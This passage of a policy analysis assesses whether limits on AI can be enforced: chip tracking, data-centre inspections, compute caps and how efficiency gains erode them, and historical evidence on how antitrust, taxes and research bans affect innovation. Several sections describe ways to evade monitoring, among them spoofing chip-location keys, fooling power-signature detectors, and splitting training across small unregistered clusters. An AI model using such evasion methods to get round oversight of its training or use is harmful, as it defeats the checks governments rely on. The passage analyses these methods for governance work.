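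The companies also choose their own auditors, and presumably pay them. Accountants who audit large American companies have a similar conflict of interest, but a public body has inspected their work since the Enron scandal. The accord creates no such body for AI. If an auditor reported that a company's controls didn't work, the board committee would be expected to make sure the company fixed them, but the company could keep selling the model in the meantime.

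## Whether the limits can be enforced

A limit on AI power is useful only if most of those it binds obey it. That depends on whether legislators can define what they forbid, whether officials can detect and punish violations, and whether companies or countries gain by complying.

Competition law and taxes do fairly well on the first three points, because they apply inside countries that already have courts, auditors and company accounts. Nvidia couldn't have hidden its purchase of Hugging Face, and tax inspectors can check a developer's invoices. Courts can fine companies that refuse to obey, so the rules can work even when companies gain nothing from obeying them. Enforcement is weaker in some cases, such as licence-and-hire deals and the AI that developers run for their own staff.

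No court can force a major power to keep a treaty. A country will keep one only while it expects to be better off in the treaty than out of it, which usually depends on whether it can check that its rivals are complying too. These checks, known as verification, matter most for limits on superintelligence and weapons.

### Following chips from the factory to the data centre

Researchers who want to cap training compute plan to verify the cap through chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and very few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, contains a detailed verification plan, but parts of it depend on unfinished technology.

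Inspectors would start at the chip factories. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. ASML of the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factories, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of missile plants under a 1987 treaty. Most countries don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it might be unable to sign a treaty on chips, but it already admits nuclear inspectors under a special arrangement. There is no international monitoring of chip production yet. China is also developing its own supply chain, which it would have to open to inspectors.

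The second step is a register, which is still only a proposal. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would list every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, along with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the list every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would stay on the list until officials had overseen its destruction, so that nobody could hide a working chip by calling it scrap.

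Location checks on AI chips have begun, though only to enforce American export controls. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will make specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks what Nvidia hardware they have and where it is, to support audits by the Commerce Department. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that no company could stop the smuggling alone.

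The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require tracking chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. A signal can prove that a chip is near a trusted server, because nothing travels faster than light. If the server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip that sent it must be within 1,500 km. A smuggler can't speed up the reply from a distant chip, but he could try to copy the chip's secret key into a device near the server and have that device answer.

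The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. Even if the technology works, Chinese officials would have little reason to trust tracking software that an American company wrote for American auditors.

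A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A company in China can rent chips in another country over the internet, so on 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access.

### Looking inside the data centre

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* says the biggest use nearly as much electricity as a million American homes, and lists the largest as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

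That uncertainty is a serious problem for the proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations. 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach it in about a month. A country could therefore break the treaty with a site that satellites might miss, and other countries would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections to find it.

Inspectors would have continuous access to registered sites. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computing needed. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could check that it used only methods on an approved list, but couldn't take data away. These checks would make it harder to disguise a forbidden run as a permitted one, but would also give two governments a veto over medium-sized training runs in every member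 country.

The treaty provides for challenge inspections of unregistered sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. An operator could delete a model in that time but could not remove thousands of chips unnoticed. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The approval rule is a bigger weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. To compensate for this weakness, MIRI's researchers rely partly on American and Chinese intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty would offer asylum.

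### Checking what a chip is computing

Inspectors at a registered site would still need to tell training from ordinary use. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than ordinary use does, so slow cables between them would make large training runs impractical but still allow people to use existing models. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared jobs and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record all traffic entering or leaving a cluster for later checks like these.

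Another approach is to measure a chip's electricity supply from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A program flagged any current that looked different from this recording. It caught nearly all the hidden training, usually within seconds, with few false alarms. But if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made the reference recording, the program could miss later training and give no sign that anything was wrong.

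The result is encouraging for such a simple method. However, the experiment used one chip and a tiny model, and the simulated cheater didn't change tactics to evade the detector, whereas a government with a large budget would.

Limits could also be built into the chips, through renewable licences like those the Future of Life Institute wants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that cloud companies already use related technology to prove to customers that their data is secure, but that it can't yet resist a government with physical possession of the chips. There is no prototype of a more ambitious scheme, which would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start. Until such methods mature, MIRI's researchers would keep inspectors at the site or have the chips switched off.

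### How a compute cap erodes

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year. MIRI's researchers assume it falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵, or 27 times as many.

Newer measurements mostly suggest faster erosion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models across many tests and estimated about sixfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess includes post-training, which the other estimates largely miss.

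The highest and lowest estimates are much further apart. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a weighted average to get 60×, though the median of the same data is 16×. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6× when the data and model size stay fixed. This second measure is too narrow for judging a cap, since developers could still use better data.

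| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Source | What a run of 10²⁴ operations would match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | The draft treaty | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Sixfold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Tenfold | Ho's best guess | 10²⁷ |
| Sixtyfold | MIRI, weighted average | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

At the sixfold rate, a legal training run after three years would match nearly half of the computing that xAI used to train Grok 4. At the tenfold rate, it would match twice the computing used for Grok 4. Officials could lower the cap, but at the sixfold rate they would have to cut it to about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations by then to keep the capability of a legal run constant. By the MIRI researchers' own estimate, 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in less than four days, and the treaty lets anyone own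 16 H100s without monitoring.

The cap on the size of training runs might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If runs stopped growing, some of that progress might stop too. But the finding relies on extrapolating from experiments with very small models to runs at least 100,000 times as large.

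Existing models could also speed up the erosion, because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers. Ho cites an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the larger one's ability and used 3% as much training compute. The treaty would leave today's models in use, so a legal training run could use their answers. The treaty's research ban is meant to slow the erosion, but officials would then have to check what thousands of scientists were working on. MIRI's researchers suggest doing this through interviews, employment records and auditors inside high-risk organisations.

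Distributed training, which spreads one run over many distant sites, is another way around the cap. If someone linked 1,000 unregistered clusters of 16 H100s each, they could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days, even if the slow connections wasted nine tenths of the computing. The treaty would forbid this, because it treats chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors would have trouble detecting it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but acknowledges that competent opponents might evade the providers.

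Models can also gain ability after training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a developer can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it produces them. The treaty limits post-training but not the use of a finished model. Barnett warns that if longer thinking made models dangerous, governments would have to monitor use as well as training. Monitoring use is much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

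*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to detect forbidden research by scanning people's prompts to AI systems and the systems' answers. Such monitoring would have to cover nearly every relevant cluster in the world to give much confidence, and whoever ran it would gain enormous power to spy on people. MIRI's researchers hoped to avoid needing it because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially. Leading developers now say that AI is increasingly building its successors, so an agreement signed today would probably need some of these checks from the start.

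Destroying a dangerous model would be no easier to verify, though the Sanders bill would require it for superintelligence. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore thinks governments must act before anyone trains such a model.

### What would happen to a country that cheated

Members of the treaty would respond to a violation first with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage a data centre, seize its chips or bomb it. That threat might deter a small country, but an attack by the United States or China on the other could start a nuclear war. Compliance by those two countries would therefore depend mostly on whether each still preferred the treaty to a race.

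Each country would also have to worry about the other leaving suddenly. The treaty lets countries keep their chips so that people can still use AI. A country that left with as much computing power as OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about nine days. Destroying the chips would give other countries much more time to react, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing models.

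Leaders would have no reason to cheat if they believed superintelligence would kill everyone, including them. But if they thought they could control it, they might expect a secret project to bring them lasting dominance. Inspectors can find out what a rival is doing, but they can't settle whether superintelligence can be controlled.

### Why autonomy is harder to inspect

A drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that a pilot steers, since both may carry a camera and a chip that processes images. The difference can be a program that a soldier installs the night before an attack and deletes afterwards. Inspectors who examined the drones would therefore learn little about what they could do a month later.

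Inspectors could learn more about an autonomous weapon by reading its software, but armies keep the software secret because an enemy who knew how the weapon recognised tanks could disguise its own. Even with the code, inspectors couldn't be sure how a trained image-recognition system would behave in a real battle.

Governments could try to verify each attack instead of each weapon. A drone could keep a sealed record of who approved the strike and when, which investigators would examine after a suspected violation. This would help an army prove that it had followed the rules, but an army that had broken them could claim that the record was destroyed with the drone.

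Battlefield evidence can also sometimes help show whether a drone was autonomous. If a drone kept pursuing a moving vehicle after jamming had cut its radio link, a pilot probably wasn't steering it, although some piloted drones trail a fibre-optic cable that can't be jammed. Investigators could more easily confirm breaches of the limits on area and duration, since people on the ground would notice drones attacking across a city for two days.

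Limits on offensive cyber research are even harder to enforce, because the research requires no factory or test range and defenders do much of the same work. Officials can check sales of finished spyware more easily, as the Wassenaar export controls showed.

### The record of earlier weapons treaties

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, left and built them too. Many more countries could have built them but didn't, and the treaty usually gets some of the credit.

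Nuclear weapons are easier to control than most weapons because they require rare materials and large industrial plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Members also benefit from being able to buy civilian nuclear technology, and many had powerful allies to protect them. The system's worst early failure was in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until its defeat in the 1991 war exposed it. Inspectors had missed the programme because they checked only what countries declared. In 1997 the agency adopted rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material, but only in countries that accept those rules.

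The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and sends inspectors to check compliance. Members declared 97 production facilities, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Chemical weapons had become less useful against armies with protective equipment, which made them easier to give up. But Syria joined in 2013 and kept using them against its own people, and Russia blocked the UN Security Council from punishing it. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

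The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted its existence in 1992.

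The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning for AI because its laboratories resembled civilian ones, and a hidden training run might resemble ordinary computing. Soviet leaders also suspected that the United States was still secretly building biological weapons, though it had stopped in 1969, and verification might have reassured them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

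The landmine treaty relies mostly on shame. The United States, Russia and China were not among the 122 countries that signed it in December 1997. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia and want mines to slow an invasion. A country at war can't complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Ukraine has declared the treaty "suspended", which the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow. A monitoring group called the withdrawals the treaty's "greatest test" (CTV News, *Landmine ban treaty facing 'greatest test'*, 2026).

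Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production of mines. Many casualties come from explosives left by old wars or occur in countries that never joined the treaty, so the toll is a poor measure of whether members obey it. The five withdrawals are better evidence of the treaty's limits, because those countries followed the rules until they decided they needed mines and then left.

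The ban on blinding lasers has lasted better. States adopted it in 1995, before any army depended on such lasers, under the same convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. It has no inspections, but no army is confirmed to have broken it in war. Armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The ban covers use and transfer but not research or testing, so it also restricts its members less than the draft treaty on superintelligence would.

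Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because it came early, as theirs would. The landmine treaty may be a better guide, since armies already want autonomous weapons for wars in which the enemy jams radio signals. Superintelligence is closer to the nuclear case, because developers now need large sites and chips from very few factories. It will become more like the biological case if better methods let small groups train dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

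### The tools compared

In the table, "at home" means inside a country whose government enforces the rule.

| Tool | Can legislators define it? | Can officials see violations? | Can they punish violators? | Do those bound gain by complying? | Evidence that would settle the disputed entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Mostly; licence-and-hire deals disputed | Yes, for large deals | Yes | Not needed | Court rulings on whether such deals count as mergers |
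| Separation and equal access | Ownership yes; equal service disputed | Ownership yes; service disputed | Yes | Not needed | Outside tests of the service that cloud companies give their own staff and their rivals |
| Agreed slowdown by companies | Disputed | Disputed | Only with a contract or a law | Yes, if all slow down | A trial in which evaluators inside a company look for an undeclared training run |
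| Taxes on AI revenue or profit | Mostly | Sales yes; in-house use disputed | Yes | Not needed | Trial audits of developers' in-house use |
| Ban on superintelligence by capability | Disputed | Disputed | At home yes; major powers no | Disputed | Tests that predict a model's dangerous abilities before training ends |
| Cap on training compute | Yes, but the number goes out of date | Large sites yes; small or linked sites disputed | At home yes; major powers no | Disputed | Trials at whole data centres against experts paid to cheat; measurements of efficiency when runs stop growing |
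| Limits on autonomous weapons | Mostly | Rarely before an attack | Major powers no | Disputed | Field trials of sealed strike records; whether armies that accept limits lose battles because of them |
| Limits on offensive cyber research | Poorly | Sales yes; research rarely | At home yes; foreign states rarely | Disputed | Comparisons of attacks and repair times before and after a restriction |

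## What the limits would do to innovation

A limit on AI can change the amount of innovation, the kind, or both. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would count a fall in that research as success, while supporters of breaking up a dominant company want more innovation and would count a fall as failure. The two aims can conflict, because a break-up that increased innovation might also speed up superintelligence research.

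Most of the proposed limits aren't in force, so nobody can measure their effects on AI directly. The best evidence comes from telephones, drugs, stem cells and a century of American tax records. In each case, researchers compared innovation that a rule or purchase affected with similar innovation that it didn't. They often measured innovation by counting patents or scientific papers. These measures are rough, because some inventions are never patented and many patents never lead to a product.

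### Opening up the Bell System

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T and its subsidiaries, the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. They also owned Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up, and the government settled in 1956. Bell kept its businesses but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries.

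Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, as a sign of how many inventors were building on Bell's work, and compared this with citations to similar patents that Bell didn't own. Free licensing increased follow-on invention by 17% over the first five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the lawsuit with allowing the commercial chip industry "to really get started".

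Free licensing didn't increase innovation in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones from other makers, so competitors could use Bell's patents for free but still couldn't reach its customers. In the journal version of their study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again find a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

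The government sued again in 1974, and this time it broke Bell up. From 1984, seven independent companies ran the local networks and had to give all long-distance providers equal access to them. AT&T kept its long-distance business, its factories and Bell Labs.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in the technologies where Bell had been active with patents in closely related technologies where it hadn't. After the government announced the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The increase came from companies outside the Bell System, mostly ones that already held patents.

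Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that Bell's successors filed about 24% fewer patents than Bell would have without the break-up, but more patents that later inventors cited heavily. This estimate is less certain than the main one because it compares Bell with a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. The government dropped an antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, which may have changed IBM's patenting too.

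The break-up also changed the direction of research. Patents in Bell's fields spread across about 7% more technical subcategories, and they cited Bell's earlier work less. One reason may be that a monopolist has little interest in ideas that threaten its own business. An engineer at Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected people to make fewer calls if they feared being recorded.

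Other changes in the early 1980s don't seem to explain the result. Software patents and new rules on data services arrived at about the same time, but the increase is still 16% without patents in those areas. Other telecommunications companies also spent more on research, so they weren't just patenting more of what they already did. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase of 15% in oil technologies after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. But this evidence comes from only two cases, more than 70 years apart. Their article *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023) warns that break-ups can be enormously costly and should happen only when cheaper remedies won't work.

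The 1984 result would carry over to AI only if a company controlled something that competitors needed and couldn't copy, as Bell controlled the local telephone lines, and if capable competitors were ready to use it. Separating cloud providers from model developers partly meets these conditions. Developers need computing power as much as long-distance companies needed local lines, but OpenAI and Anthropic can choose between several clouds, while most households had one local telephone company, so the gain from separation would probably be smaller. The Bell study is even weaker evidence about splitting a frontier developer into several competing ones, because the 1984 break-up mainly separated different kinds of business.

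Frontier AI research is also more concentrated than telephone research was. The figures in the study imply that Bell filed at most about 8% of the patents in its own fields, so other inventors could easily make up for its decline. Google DeepMind used about a quarter of the computing power of the five largest American AI developers at the end of 2025. If separation from Google's cloud reduced DeepMind's work by 24%, as the break-up reduced Bell's patents, the five developers together would lose about 6% of their work, and few outsiders could afford to replace it.

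Bell's free patent licensing of 1956 would be harder to repeat with AI. An AI developer's most valuable assets are its trained models, data and unpublished methods, which a patent licence doesn't cover. A government would have to order companies to share these, as a judge ordered Google to share search data. Bell could tolerate free licensing because regulators allowed it a steady return on its investments. OpenAI has no such guarantee and might spend less on models it had to give away. Sharing the most capable models would also spread their dangerous abilities.

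AI companies could face the same problem that Bell's competitors did after 1956. If Google had to license its models but could keep rival assistants off Android phones, those rivals might have better technology but still have few customers.

Innovation can also increase without benefiting the country's own companies. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that foreign companies entered the American market after the break-up. The United States went from a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988. People who worry about China's progress in AI might object to a similar result even if total innovation rose.

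### Buying a rival's project to end it

In 2013 the drug company Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a potential competitor to its very profitable drug Acthar, and didn't develop it. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma tested how common such purchases are by following more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They called a purchase overlapping if the buyer already had or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way.

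Drug projects bought by companies with overlapping drugs were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects bought by other companies. The difference appeared only after the purchase, and mainly where the buyer faced few competitors or its own patent had years left. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the competition authorities. This is consistent with some buyers wanting to protect their existing drugs.

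Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the buyers bought the companies just for their scientists. Only 22% of the inventors at the purchased companies went on to work for the buyer, and they didn't become more productive there. The researchers estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of purchases were killer acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year. Without them, the share of drug projects that continued would have been more than 4% higher.

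The usual reply is that start-ups need the prospect of a sale to attract investors. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of producing a successful product. If that product would be worth $80 million to an independent company, the average return is $8 million, so investors won't fund the project. If a large company would pay $150 million to keep the product off the market, the average return is $15 million, so they will. Forbidding the sale wouldn't bring the product to market, because nobody would start the project.

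Cunningham and colleagues accept that the prospect of a sale to a large company can encourage investment in start-ups, but only if the buyer pays more than the project is worth on its own. That prospect can also distort research, because a founder who hopes to sell to a large company has a reason to imitate its products. The researchers leave open whether killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a potential rival to shut down its project, reduce innovation overall, but they doubt that allowing them is the best way to encourage start-ups.

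Economists disagree about how acquisitions by technology companies affect innovation. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on "kill zones", areas where investors stop funding start-ups after a dominant company has bought one. They also cite Luís Cabral, who warns that stricter merger rules in high technology could discourage innovation. Even in the drug industry, more than nine in ten purchases weren't killer acquisitions, so banning all purchases by large companies would block many harmless deals to stop a few harmful ones. Officials could instead focus on purchases of start-ups whose work overlaps with the buyer's in markets with little competition, which would leave most start-ups free to sell.

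The drug results would apply to AI only if a buyer could end a project for good. A patent can stop everyone else from making a drug, but developers can keep using an open model after its maker is bought. AI also depends more on a few skilled people than drug development does. In licence-and-hire deals the buyer hires the leading staff, so their work is more likely to continue.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face doesn't fit this theory well, because Hugging Face doesn't make chips. Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq fits better, since Groq designed chips that competed with Nvidia's. But Nvidia now sells processors based on Groq's technology, so it hasn't shelved the invention. Any harm would come from losing a company that might have sold the same technology for less or developed it differently.

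### Taxes on profits and on inventors

A tax can reduce innovation in one place without reducing it overall if inventors move elsewhere. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) separated inventors' moves from an overall loss of innovation by following American inventors who had patented since 1920. They linked each inventor's patents, employer and home state to the taxes there. They compared inventors in different tax brackets within the same state, and used changes in federal taxes to check that local economic conditions weren't causing the results.

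If a state raised its corporate tax so that a company kept 76 cents of each extra dollar of profit instead of 80 (5% less), the state's patents would fall by about 6.5% to 14%, by these estimates. But inventors who worked for companies would each produce only about 2.5% fewer patents. Akcigit and colleagues conclude that almost all of the state's loss comes from invention moving to other states. For the country as a whole, the effect of corporate taxes was much smaller.

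Personal income taxes did more real harm. If inventors kept 5% less of each extra dollar they earned, each would produce about 4% fewer patents on average. Some inventors also moved, but most of a state's loss came from people inventing less. The average quality of patents, measured by later citations, didn't change much under either tax.

The effects of both taxes on individual inventors became weaker after 1970. Inventors also responded less to taxes in places where many other people worked in their field. Both findings suggest that a modest tax wouldn't quickly empty the San Francisco area of AI researchers. But the study doesn't cover moves abroad, which matter more for a federal tax. Moving a family to another country is usually harder than moving it to another state, though renting a data centre abroad may be no harder than renting one in another state.

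The proposed AI taxes also work differently from the taxes in the study. A company can usually deduct salaries and research costs before it pays tax on its profit. A tax on tokens or computing has no such deduction, so it can make research more expensive, and a developer that makes no profit must still pay it. The Sanders share tax would partly resemble a personal tax, since it would reduce the value of shares that employees receive as pay. Halving that value would be a far larger change than the tax changes in the study, so the study's estimates can't predict the result.

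The difference grows as research uses more AI. If computing is 20% of a laboratory's research budget, a 3% tax on it raises the cost of research by 0.6%. If AI agents take over much of the work and computing rises to 80% of the budget, the same tax adds 2.4%. Income tax won't make an AI agent work less, but its owner may run fewer agents if each one costs more. The historical results would hold only if human effort remained the main limit on research.

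### Stem cells and dangerous viruses

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only to study existing groups of cells, called lines. Research on new lines remained legal if somebody else paid for it.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how much research built on 16 important early papers in the field. They compared it with research on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that was discovered at about the same time and wasn't affected by the policy, and compared American scientists with those elsewhere. After the announcement, American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below its expected level.

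Most of the damage was temporary. American output was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Scientists at the best-known universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other funding. Those who worked with foreign partners also lost less. The policy therefore shifted research towards people who already had money and connections.

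*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted all 1,847 papers in the field and found no significant overall loss. Americans contributed to 34% of the papers, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem-cell research.

The two results are compatible if the loss came early. Scientists published only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so a large early fall would barely affect a total that runs to 2010. The choice of comparison also matters. When Furman and colleagues used other stem-cell research as the comparison, they found a clear American loss only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison because scientists could switch to the other research when the policy made it difficult to work in the field they preferred.

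Vakili and colleagues also show that research became concentrated in the several states that began to fund it, especially California. Those states provided $250 million in 2007 alone. American scientists also worked more with colleagues in countries with looser rules, such as Britain and Israel. But research on creating new cell lines, which the policy had targeted, did fall in the United States. The policy changed the direction of American research more than the amount, although some of the unwanted work continued abroad.

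Countries with stricter rules lost more. Ten of them, including Germany and Japan, produced 28% of the world's papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Countries like these typically made the research illegal instead of just refusing to pay for it. They may also have had less interest in it for cultural or religious reasons, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

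In October 2014, the US government placed a similar limit on virus research by pausing funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. The pause first stopped about 20 projects, but officials later let roughly half of them continue, some after only a brief interruption. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such experiments. With so few projects, it is hard to tell how much research moved abroad or shifted to safer questions.

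The stricter stem-cell laws are a better guide to the effects of a superintelligence ban than the funding limits, because private companies pay for most frontier AI research and would lose little if federal grants ended. Those laws suggest that a ban can greatly reduce research in the countries that adopt it, while research continues in countries with looser rules.

A stem-cell laboratory also needs far less equipment than a frontier AI developer. To relocate, the developer would have to find thousands of advanced chips in a country that allows the work, so less AI research might move. But a company can copy a model to a foreign data centre in hours. If AI agents do much of the research, they can move with the model, and fewer human researchers have to emigrate.

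Research moving abroad can be good or bad, depending on the aim. Patients could still benefit from a stem-cell discovery that an American scientist made with Israeli colleagues, but a dangerous AI system would be just as dangerous if it were built abroad.

The virus pause is closest to the pause in the Sanders bill, which would also end once officials had written rules. But the virus pause lasted three years, and at the recent rate of growth, the computing used in the largest AI training runs would multiply by 125 in that time. The virus pause's exemptions are a useful precedent, because officials could similarly let particular AI safety or medical projects continue. A vague boundary would still discourage permitted work, as the Wassenaar controls threatened to do when security researchers couldn't tell what they were allowed to share.

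### How to tell whether a limit is helping or harming

Governments should start collecting data before a limit takes effect, since they can't reconstruct much of it afterwards, and continue for several years. A study of the stem-cell policy done in 2003 would have found a severe loss, but one that looked only at 2007 would have found no clear loss. Counts of patents and papers will be less useful than in older studies, because AI can now help people write both with little effort. Better measures would include the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, the number of products that customers keep using, and the number of new drugs that succeed in trials.

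If legislators separated cloud businesses from model development, the best sign of success would be more capable models from developers that cloud companies don't own, at lower prices and using a wider range of methods. Officials should compare these models with those from countries that kept the two businesses together. They should also track research spending by the developers that cloud companies used to own. If that spending fell and nobody else's rose, the separation would be doing harm.

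Officials could follow each acquired project for several years. For Hugging Face, they could record how quickly the platform supports new chips from Nvidia's competitors and whether developers keep publishing models for those chips. To test whether blocking deals hurts start-ups, they could compare early investment in fields where they have blocked purchases with early investment in similar fields where they haven't. A lasting fall only in the fields with blocked purchases would support the claim that start-ups need buyers.

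Measuring a tax's effect on innovation requires worldwide figures on research computing. If research computing fell by 100,000 chips in the United States and rose by 90,000 in Canada, most of the research would have moved. Without an increase elsewhere, the loss would be real, but a government that wanted to slow AI might consider it a success. Legislators should therefore state their aim before they see the results.

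Anyone judging a ban on superintelligence would need separate figures for the research it forbids and the research it allows. A fall in forbidden research would count in the ban's favour only if the work didn't move abroad or continue in secret. Medical AI would be a good test of whether the ban harms permitted research. If fewer AI-designed drugs entered trials than in countries without a ban, and the gap persisted for years, the ban would be stopping work that its supporters say they want to keep.
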